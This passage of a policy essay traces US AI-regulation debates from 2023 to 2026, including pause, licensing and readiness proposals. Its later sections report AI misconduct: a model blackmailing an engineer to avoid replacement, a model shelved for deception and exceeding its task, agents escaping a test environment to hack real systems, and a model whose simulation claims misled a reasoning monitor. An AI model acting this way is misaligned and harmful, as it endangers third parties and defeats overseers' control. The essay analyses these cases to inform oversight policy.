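The other witnesses disagreed about a new agency. Marcus supported one, with safety reviews like those the FDA conducts for drugs and the power to recall a product. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought existing agencies could do the job and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than for the models themselves. Senator Lindsey Graham liked licensing and compared it with the permission needed to build a nuclear plant, but warned that it would never work properly unless it dealt with China. Altman replied that some controls had to have global effect, though a world organization might not be necessary. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Durbin that American power over the chip supply and the AI companies could help the United States set international standards.

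On September 8, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the subcommittee, published a framework for a law. As outlined by Blumenthal's office, the framework would have created an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses. To get a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, handling data and reporting accidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The outline didn't specify whether a company needed the license before training a model or only before releasing it.

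The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would require a license, and facial recognition as an example of a high-risk use. Their plan therefore covered products already in use, which the pause letter and Altman's testimony had not covered. It also let people sue AI companies over breaches of privacy and violations of civil rights. Its export controls on advanced models and chips and its regular reports on how AI was affecting employment resemble the later readiness agenda. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework a "strong and positive step", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*.

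### Klein in July 2023

Between Altman's testimony and the senators' framework, Klein gave an interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that offers career advice. He had "a fair amount of scepticism" then that AGI would arrive soon, but he favored stricter rules for AI companies than he proposed in March 2025, when he thought AGI was two to three years away.

Klein wanted to slow AI "through forcing it to be better". The government would set a standard that products had to meet before companies could release them. His main example was interpretability, the ability to explain why a model behaves as it does. He thought supporters could win a political fight for a standard that would immediately rule out the leading systems, because their developers didn't know how to meet it. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had kept explainability in his plans for AI even after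 people told him it might be impossible.

Such a rule could delay new products for longer than the six-month pause, since it would last until researchers solved the problem. Klein still thought it had better political prospects. He didn't believe a campaign could win by telling companies to pause because they were going to kill everybody, but governments often refuse to allow a product until somebody shows that it works. To enforce the rule, officials would have had to distinguish true explanations of a model's behavior from merely plausible ones. VandeHei and Allen complained in June 2025 that the companies still understood their models poorly, but did not propose making that understanding a condition of release.

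Klein also wanted to make developers liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. A microwave manufacturer, he said, would owe nothing if he hit somebody with the microwave, but would have to pay if it exploded because a four-year-old had pressed all the buttons. An AI company facing such a rule would test its models thoroughly, knowing that a court might later read its internal emails. He considered it plainly negligent to release a model that users could easily trick into giving real help with building a bioweapon. Liability does less to deter the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

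He was less sure about audits and licenses. He liked the idea of audits, but after talking to some auditors he was far from convinced that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them, and he worried about "audit-washing". He had wavered on licensing. If AI was a weapon, it obviously belonged in a closely regulated facility, but if it was a consumer product, Google, Meta and Microsoft could afford the lawyers to get a license and smaller companies might not. He expected Congress to become nervous about creating something close to a government-protected monopoly.

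An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants seemed even harder to him. Several countries had built nuclear bombs despite the inspections, even though uranium is difficult to get and enrich. He asked whether the United States would bomb Brazil if Brazil wanted a powerful AI of its own.

Klein strongly supported public spending on AI research, with a good share of it for safety and interpretability. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, guessed that the world did about 100 times as much research on making AI more capable as on controlling it, and hoped to reduce that to ten times. Klein agreed. He also wanted the government to pay enough to attract the 300 experts, to develop AI for public needs that had no obvious business model, and to stop companies from making money by using AI to manipulate consumers.

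### What he kept and what he dropped

In March 2025 Klein was still interested in institutions and still wanted a government that understood AI. He also still asked what the technology was for. He told Tyler Cowen that he hoped systems like AlphaFold would help develop drugs, in keeping with his earlier preference for narrow scientific tools over chatbots. He now said much more than before about how agencies hire, reorganize and deal with bottlenecks.

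The earlier demands on companies mostly disappeared. When Cowen asked Klein on Conversations with Tyler how the government should prepare for AGI, he didn't mention liability, limits on business models or standards that a model must meet before release. Calls for research had also faded, as Marcus complained.

This is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it looks, because Cowen asked about the government's own workforce, Klein was promoting a book about state capacity, and Buchanan was there to explain what the Biden administration had done. Klein may have supported developer liability as much as before. But he asked Buchanan why nobody could say what to do except control chips, though he had given several answers himself 20 months earlier.

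Klein didn't explain the change, but one possible reason is in the 2023 interview. He said that policy never keeps up with exponential progress. If AI improved at a moderate pace, new institutions could learn alongside it, but if it took off very fast, there was almost nothing to do "but hope for the best". By 2025 he believed the faster forecast, or something close to it, so he may have expected less from rules and therefore asked less of the companies, even as he became more worried about what they were building.

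### Pause, licensing and readiness compared

| | Pause | Licensing | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Plans to train a model stronger than GPT-4, probably measured by compute | A model above a limit on compute or capability, or one for a high-risk use | The prospect of AGI within a few years |
| Who must act | All leading labs, or governments if the labs refuse | Congress, a new agency and the companies that need licenses | Mostly Congress and existing federal agencies |
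| What is forbidden | Training above the limit for at least six months | Training or releasing a covered model without permission | Very little for American labs, apart from selling or sharing restricted technology abroad |
| Which harm it addresses | Loss of control, along with propaganda and lost jobs | Dangerous capabilities and, in the senators' version, everyday harms such as breaches of privacy | An unprepared government, lost jobs and a Chinese lead |
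| Cost if AGI comes late | At least six months' delay to useful models | Years of paperwork and an advantage for large companies | Low for expertise, high for chip controls and data centers |

If AGI comes late, the pause would probably be less of a burden than its reputation suggests, provided it ends after six months. A licensing agency would be much harder to get rid of. As with the ban on supersonic flight, its rules could discourage people from developing safer technology that the rules didn't anticipate. The burden of the readiness agenda would vary by measure, since it includes both the least burdensome measures in the table and some of the most burdensome.

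If AGI comes soon, the readiness proposals have the opposite problem, because most of them would give officials no power to stop the release of a model they found to be dangerous. CAISI already lacks that power over the models it sees early. Developers would have to comply with a pause or a license requirement whether they liked it or not.

The approaches also depend on one another. The agency Altman described would have needed many of the same experts Klein wanted, and a pause would have needed inspectors. So a supporter of licensing had good reason to welcome the readiness agenda as a first step, though the columnists seldom said what the next step would be.

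### Why the demands on companies faded

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Congress never passed a licensing law. In spring 2024 four other senators offered a narrower plan, limited to the very largest models and to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, according to the Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. That May, Schumer's bipartisan group left most of the bill-writing to the committees, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*.

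A columnist in March 2025 could reasonably have concluded that licensing would not pass, but VandeHei and Allen relayed the token tax and the joint committee, though neither was about to pass either. Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill for government oversight of the most advanced systems. PYMNTS noted that the bill ran counter to the White House's preference for minimal regulation.

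Trump's return made new rules less likely and gave companies less reason to ask for them. Fortune (2025) contrasted Altman's 2023 testimony with his appearance before the Senate in May 2025, when he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He had a commercial interest in both positions, since a licence might have protected OpenAI from smaller competitors in 2023 but could have delayed its own products in 2025.

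But the change had started before the election. In October 2024 an essay in Time warned that AGI was an "impending reality" and might become uncontrollable. It proposed what it called "light-touch" rules, which would let the government see what the labs were building and make them protect it from theft. The essay also cited a July 2023 survey in which 82 percent of Americans wanted AI development to go "slowly and deliberately", so public opinion does not obviously explain the gentler proposals.

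The change was not limited to the US. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) describes a Canadian government task force on AI strategy in which only four of the 30 members focused on safety. The rest were there to talk about growth, and Trump can't have been the main reason for that.

Competition with China is a better explanation, because the columnists gave it themselves. VandeHei and Allen wrote for Axios in May 2025 that even if someone throttled American progress, "China would keep racing ahead." People raised the same objection in 2023, but the Future of Life Institute could answer then that rivals were more than six months behind. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, far fewer people in Washington would have accepted that answer.

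The objection also holds only if losing the lead is more dangerous than keeping up the pace. Some supporters of chip controls draw a different conclusion from the race. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire argued in 2026 that a larger American lead would let the country regulate its own companies without giving China the advantage. The columnists also wanted to preserve the lead, but they rarely suggested using some of it to slow down.

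The belief that nobody could stop AI was probably just as important. VandeHei and Allen ended their May column with Amodei's remark that "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it." He said the only thing that would work was to steer the train "10 degrees in a different direction". Amodei was talking mainly about jobs, and none of the measures he offered, such as better data and a small tax, required Anthropic or anyone else to train models more slowly.

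The train was an odd image for Amodei to choose, since he headed a frontier lab and was helping to drive AI development himself. He was right that Anthropic couldn't stop the industry alone, because a company that stopped would lose its customers and researchers to the others. But governments might still be able to stop all the companies together. A forum essay, *What if we just didn’t build AGI*, complained that certain circles took the arrival of AGI for granted and debated only when it would come and whether anyone could align it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise objected to governments behaving as though the race "has its own momentum".

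By 2025 the labs had also trained many models stronger than GPT-4 without causing a catastrophe. This must have made another warning less persuasive, though it doesn't show that the next models would be safe. Klein had told 80,000 Hours that Congress would probably act only after something went wrong.

### Calls to stop in 2025

Some writers who weren't regular columnists still wanted to stop AI development. Bratrud published his Minnesota Star Tribune essay seven weeks after Roose's column. He wanted auditors to examine every advanced model and developers to build in an emergency shutdown like a nuclear reactor's. He also wanted to ban the development of models "capable of autonomous goal formation" until developers could document a proven way to contain them.

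Bratrud cited the race with China for the opposite purpose from VandeHei and Allen. He blamed competition with Chinese labs for the neglect of safety, and thought the slim American lead gave the country a brief chance to act. He conceded that forecasts of superintelligence by 2027 might be wrong by decades, but asked whether readers would bet humanity's future on a sudden slowdown in AI progress.

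His ban would have been difficult to write into law. An AI agent asked to fix a program will set itself smaller goals along the way, such as finding the file with the error. If "autonomous goal formation" were read strictly, the ban could cover many ordinary agents, but if it were read loosely, the ban might miss a dangerous system until it acted. A compute limit is cruder, but a company can at least work out whether it has exceeded the limit.

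In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement than its 2023 letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and Wozniak and Steve Bannon.

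Unlike the 2023 letter, which had a date but no agreed test of safety, the 2025 statement set conditions for lifting its ban but no date, so the ban could last for decades or forever. The ban applied only to systems far better than people at nearly everything, so companies could keep improving today's models. This made the statement easier to support, but somebody would have to decide when a company's next model had become an attempt at superintelligence.

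### Slowing down returned in 2026

Klein's prediction that Congress would need a scare fits 2026 fairly well. The alarm over Mythos came in the spring, and by summer people inside and outside the labs were again asking how to slow the work down.

In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes a deal among the major powers that includes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would move toward superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The slower pace would give governments time to solve the problems a fast transition would cause, including loss of control, mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries.

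Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, wanted the labs to reveal "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. This conflicted with the security measures many people wanted in 2025, which were meant to protect training methods too. The conflict would be smaller under a working agreement, because each country would want the other to see that it was keeping its promise. But if the agreement broke down, the labs could not take back what they had revealed. Kokotajlo and his co-authors knew that Congress was gridlocked and relations with China were tense, but he thought it was still worth recommending what would actually be good.

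On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not call for an immediate pause. In 2023 Klein had found it strange that so many people who feared AI worked at the labs building it, and so few had moved to Washington to press for rules. The letter's signatories still worked at the labs, but they were asking Washington for help.

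Amodei called for a slowdown in September, 16 months after saying that nobody could stop the train. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the call. In November he proposed legislation for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still opposed a general pause. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab that built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

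The power to block training resembles licensing, but Amodei's version seems easier on companies because they could begin training unless officials objected, rather than having to wait for approval. If the agency were slow or understaffed, the work would continue. Either system needs officials who understand an unreleased model well enough to decide, and CAISI's small budget would not pay for many of them.

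The waiting period is closer to the 2023 pause, though much shorter. METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months, so 60 to 90 days is between half and four-fifths of the time one doubling takes. That might be enough time to test a model and fix an obvious fault, but probably not to solve a hard research problem. The wait would also let a Chinese lab a few months behind close some of the gap, unless China agreed to wait too.

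David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar but still advised Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that the leading labs were trying to shape the rules for their own benefit. Klein had raised a similar worry about licenses in 2023. The objection is reasonable when applied to compulsory assessments and resident evaluators, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford more easily than a new competitor. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would hold back whichever lab had the strongest model and give the others time to catch up.

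Congress was considering something milder. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it would require large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits. Altman had asked for such audits in 2023, but the article mentions no licensing requirement. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the original draft would have overridden state laws specifically regulating what developers do before deploying a model. This would probably have prevented states from licensing the training of frontier models.

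On the left, Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted to halt data center construction nationwide until strong regulations were in place. This would be easier to verify than a pause in training, because an inspector can see a building site. But labs could keep training in their existing data centers, and might build new ones abroad, where Sullivan least wanted them. McGuire thought neither a "draconian pause" nor a system with almost no federal rules, like the existing one, could last politically, and proposed that the government test models before deployment, as it does with drugs.

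## Where misalignment still appeared

Most of the people who wanted to stop AI development feared misalignment. The 2025 columnists worried about it too, but they had three different problems in mind:

- Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can stop it.
- Bad behavior in tests, such as lying, making threats or breaking rules while developers examine a model.
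- Unclear instructions, in which a system does what somebody asked but the request left out something important.

Loss of control might justify stopping a company. Bad behavior in tests calls for testers and someone with the power to act on the results. Officials can do a lot about unclear instructions themselves by working out what they want before they ask for it.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 and disclosed that the model was capable of "extreme blackmail behavior". In their May 28 column for Axios, VandeHei and Allen described the test that showed this behavior. The model had access to emails suggesting that an engineer would soon take it offline and replace it, and revealing that the engineer was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair.

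VandeHei and Allen called it "an irony" that Amodei warned them about AI after spending the day on stage promoting Claude. The proposals that followed were about jobs, taxes and better-informed politicians. None of them would have changed how Anthropic tested its models or what it had to do after a result like this one.

VandeHei and Allen returned to the test on June 9, when they wrote in Axios that even Anthropic could not fully explain why the model had made the threat. They quoted Altman saying that OpenAI had "certainly" not solved interpretability, and Amodei saying that the industry's lack of understanding of its own creations was essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. They also complained that neither the government nor the public was demanding a better understanding. Meanwhile, the House had put a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into Trump's budget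 bill. VandeHei and Allen did not ask for public money for interpretability research, which Klein had wanted in 2023, or for a requirement to publish alarming test results, though either would have been an obvious next step. They ended with the chief executives' argument that companies would learn to control their models because nobody would trust a machine that made threats.

An essay in Tech Policy Press argued that such reports were too dramatic. Anthropic had asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and supplied the plan to shut it down and the evidence of the affair. The essay called the threats inevitable in that setting. It also argued that AI is a "black box" because of its scale and complexity, not because the model has mysterious inner morals.

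The essay was right that the test does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But real inboxes also contain secrets, and a company that gives an AI assistant access to its email would want to know that the assistant might use them. The test is a useful warning of that possible failure, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

The blackmail test came up again in January 2026, when Axios summarized a long essay by Amodei. He warned that there was so much money in AI that leaders would be tempted to play down its risks. Axios cited the blackmail, which Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily, as an example of a red flag they might hide. The column's call to action, also from Amodei, was for wealthy individuals to help solve the problem.

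### "What if they're right?"

VandeHei and Allen took loss of control most seriously in their June 16 column for Axios, which centered on p(doom), the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Musk had put it as high as 20 percent and Amodei at 10 to 25 percent. VandeHei and Allen asked readers whether they would board a plane with those odds of crashing. At least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology.

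The estimates are personal judgments, and nobody has a method for calculating such a number. They still matter politically, because it is unusual for the head of a company to say that its industry has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Pichai thought the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but he was optimistic because he thought people would be more likely to unite against it as it grew. His reasoning holds only if the danger becomes obvious while people can still do something about it.

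VandeHei and Allen explained how people might lose control of AI. To justify their valuations, companies need AI agents that can work on big problems with little supervision, and nobody fully understands how these agents reach their decisions. In tests, models had already tried to deceive people about their intentions. Once a system could act on its own at an expert level, very little would stop it from pursuing its own interests.

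This was the only 2025 Axios column that paired loss of control with specific safeguards. It called for a way to find out whether a model had this capability before anyone used it, and "a foolproof kill switch" to stop it. VandeHei and Allen also complained that companies told a few people in government what their models could do, but not Congress or any other third party "with teeth". They didn't say who should run the tests, who should control the switch or what law would create either. Friedman was the only other columnist to back a comparable safeguard, Mundie's trust adjudicator.

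A kill switch is simple while a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can turn them off. It fails if the model has copied itself elsewhere, if the weights are public, or if nobody notices that anything is wrong. The blackmail test suggests that a model might also resist being shut off, since the model made its threat when it faced replacement. VandeHei and Allen added that an American switch would not stop a Chinese system. They quoted Vice President JD Vance, who did not know whether the government could intervene against an out-of-control AI and worried that China would keep going if the United States paused.

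### Klein's everyday version

Klein raised the problem of unclear instructions in his March 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler. He said people mostly discussed alignment in terms of a superintelligence that "makes us all into paperclips", from a well-known thought experiment about a machine with a badly chosen goal. He thought alignment was a constant question for ordinary systems too. Before an agency used AI, he wanted to know what prompt the agency had given the system and what the system was supposed to value.

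Suppose a state tells an AI system to reduce improper unemployment payments. The system could follow that instruction and improve the error figures by rejecting every application with a missing document, even from people who plainly qualify. To prevent this, officials would have to decide how many wrongful refusals they would accept to stop one wrongful payment, then check the system's decisions against cases where they know the right answer.

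Klein's remark therefore suggests that an agency should settle its aims before buying the system or dismissing anyone, a policy it could adopt immediately. His remedy assumes that the system will follow clear instructions, which by the autumn of 2026 was a large assumption to make about the most capable models.

### Dowd's column on extinction

Maureen Dowd, another New York Times columnist, wrote about the end of humanity in a column that the Everett Herald republished on October 1, 2025 as *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look*. Dowd (2025) begins with the flirtatious "companions" in Musk's Grok chatbot, then turns to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and their new book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

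Yudkowsky compared existing models to "small, cute hatchling dragons" that would soon grow up, breathe fire and be smarter than people. He thought it was stupid to plan on winning a war against a smarter opponent. Soares added that a system doesn't need human emotions to pursue a goal, and that AI was already solving problems in ways nobody intended. Both argued that a superior system could release a lethal virus, command robots or pay people to do what it wanted.

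They wanted governments to sign international treaties like those meant to prevent nuclear war, and to enforce them by bombing a data center if diplomacy failed. None of the readiness columns proposed anything nearly as drastic. Dowd shared their alarm and wrote that "AI will turn on us", but she thought stopping AI development was far-fetched while so much money was at stake and Trump was close to the technology companies.

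Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known researchers, had worked on a problem close to VandeHei and Allen's kill switch. When Dowd met him in 2017, he was studying how to make an AI want to keep its off switch even after it began modifying itself. He had since concluded that the world needed more drastic measures.

Dowd also reported why politicians avoided the subject. Soares had gone to Capitol Hill the week before and found sympathetic lawmakers unwilling to speak publicly because they feared sounding "a little too crazy". Political groups with more than $200 million from Silicon Valley were ready to oppose candidates who resisted faster AI development. VandeHei and Allen showed some of the same caution in June, when they told readers they were not trying to be "doomers".

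Klein interviewed Yudkowsky on his podcast that autumn, so he had not lost interest in the larger danger. But extinction was becoming a less common topic. By March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed that people had started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and had stopped talking about the end of the world.

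### If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). People would therefore have supervised it less than its predecessors, even though its behavior called for closer supervision.

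If OpenAI had released the model anyway, retraining programs and unemployment benefits would not have changed how it behaved. Neither would a token tax, which would have given the government 3 percent of the revenue.

Export controls on chips would not have stopped an American company from running its model in American data centers. In theory they could have made it easier for OpenAI to wait, by keeping Chinese competitors further behind. But they would not have eased the pressure from OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, which had the same access to American chips. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies taking different positions on whether to slow down while both prepared to go public.

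Lab security would have helped somewhat more. It could not have protected customers who gave the released model access to their own files and accounts, but many of the measures that keep spies out of a company also keep a model in. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks, the Reuters reporter Deepa Seetharaman wrote. It used the time to isolate its training systems, control their network connections and expand its monitoring. The columnists and their sources mostly wanted better security because of China and other dangerous users, but it also offers some protection against the models themselves.

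Government experts might have learned about the problem before release, since CAISI gets early access to OpenAI's models. But the new classified tests were about hacking, and testing for deception is different from measuring whether a model can write an attack program. The tester has to create a situation in which deceiving the user would be useful and the model has no sign that anyone is checking.

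Even if CAISI had found the deception, it would have told OpenAI only what the company already knew, and it couldn't have prevented the release. The Commerce Department might have tried export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June, but those controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners and are poorly suited to a deceptive model. A joint congressional committee with subpoena power could have questioned Altman, but probably only after customers had begun using the model.

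Klein's advice about clear aims would have helped least with the most pressing problem, which was that an agency could have written excellent instructions and still bought a model that didn't stay within them.

So a third-party test "with teeth", which VandeHei and Allen proposed but left unfinished, is the remedy that comes closest. A licensing agency or Amodei's proposed power to block risky training could have provided the enforcement, but neither existed. OpenAI stopped the model because its own standards required it. The company had introduced an alignment test for Astra models that could block them even from internal use, according to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra.

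The decision gives some support to the chief executives' argument from June 2025, since a company gave up a launch rather than sell an assistant that its customers couldn't trust. The incentive to do so is weaker when customers wouldn't notice the fault because the model's deception succeeds, or when a competitor is about to release something better. VandeHei and Allen had described the same weakness in Axios in April 2026, when Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public. They wrote that no regulator had forced Anthropic to do this and that "others might not do the same."

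### Models that broke into real systems

OpenAI's tests caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic's tests had missed a serious one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the model connected to the internet.

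Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It used a disposable email service to register an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated the attack as part of the exercise.

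When Anthropic first reported three of these cases on July 30, it blamed the models' false belief that everything they found was part of the exercise. If so, wrong instructions would have caused the incidents, a problem similar to the one Klein described. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation and concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

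The main evidence came from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and changed what it could see. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so their rate on the real internet may be higher or lower.

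None of this amounted to an AI system seizing control. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or hid what they had done. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products, and the company thought its newest blocking systems would have caught the behavior. But its testing before release had not revealed a problem this serious. One of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident even afterwards, because the model's repeated statements about a simulation led the monitor, too, to treat the incident as simulated.

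Anthropic was also slow to find its own failures. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but the company's first search missed it, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as bad.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings on August 4. The incident shows that government testers can discover misalignment by accident while measuring hacking ability. It also shows that testers can cause harm, and the institute stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests.

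The incidents also exposed a weakness in the plan to brief Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter attributed the incidents to the faulty setup "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and Anthropic later backed away from it. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Members of Congress who had relied on the letter would have misunderstood what happened.

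### How large the risk was in late 2026

Anthropic publishes its own estimates of how likely misalignment is to cause a catastrophe. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from the models the company had deployed that summer was very low but "not fully negligible". Those models included Claude Opus 4, the one in the blackmail test. A developer can therefore consider a model unlikely to do great harm, partly because it isn't capable enough, even if it behaves alarmingly in an experiment.

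By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment in important settings from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this estimate on claims that the company's models probably can't do much serious harm unnoticed, that the known forms of misalignment are not expected to cause much damage, and that a severe hidden form is very unlikely. The report adds that this could be wrong, because abilities might change suddenly as models grow and models might be better than Anthropic thinks at recognizing tests.

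Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but their main reason was the models' limited abilities rather than the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

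Jurkovic and colleagues had limited access and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. In November, with much more access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. METR thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that risk.

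A safety argument that depends on models' limited abilities gets weaker as the models improve. At the pace METR measured in 2026, an assessment of July's models could be badly out of date by the following spring.

### Did the columnists neglect the main danger?

Yudkowsky and Soares would surely answer yes. If AGI might kill everyone, retraining paralegals and making sure an American company builds it first are both beside the point. VandeHei and Allen gave readers estimates of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, then offered two safeguards without saying who should provide them. They put much more work into policies for unemployment than into policies for a danger they treated as possibly fatal.

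A more favorable view is that nobody in 2025 knew how to make a very capable model reliably safe, so no law could simply have required it. Alignment researchers needed ways to measure the problem and time to work on it. Government testers could help with measurement, and a longer lead over China might provide some time. Anthropic similarly concluded from its own failures that building tests that predict a model's real behavior was an open research problem, and gave this as one reason to slow frontier development.

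In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thought even the methods for measuring misalignment were less advanced than people assumed. No settled method existed for testing whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A model might do well on an alignment test because training had taught it to pass such tests. Cotra worried that the science was not yet ready for proposals to have outsiders audit the labs, since an auditor needs a clear claim to check.

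This is a good argument for government testing and public research, but it only partly defends the columns. VandeHei and Allen asked for a way to detect dangerous capabilities, which is what CAISI mostly looks for. Mythos 5 was a surprise because of how it behaved, and testers could have measured its hacking ability exactly without predicting that behavior. The columns also proposed nothing that would require the labs to use a longer lead to work on alignment.

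The choice of tester matters too. In September 2026 Amodei offered to place outside evaluators such as METR inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, close social ties to people at the labs, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR's critical October review suggests that these ties don't prevent it from reaching unwelcome conclusions. But Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR after a bad report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.
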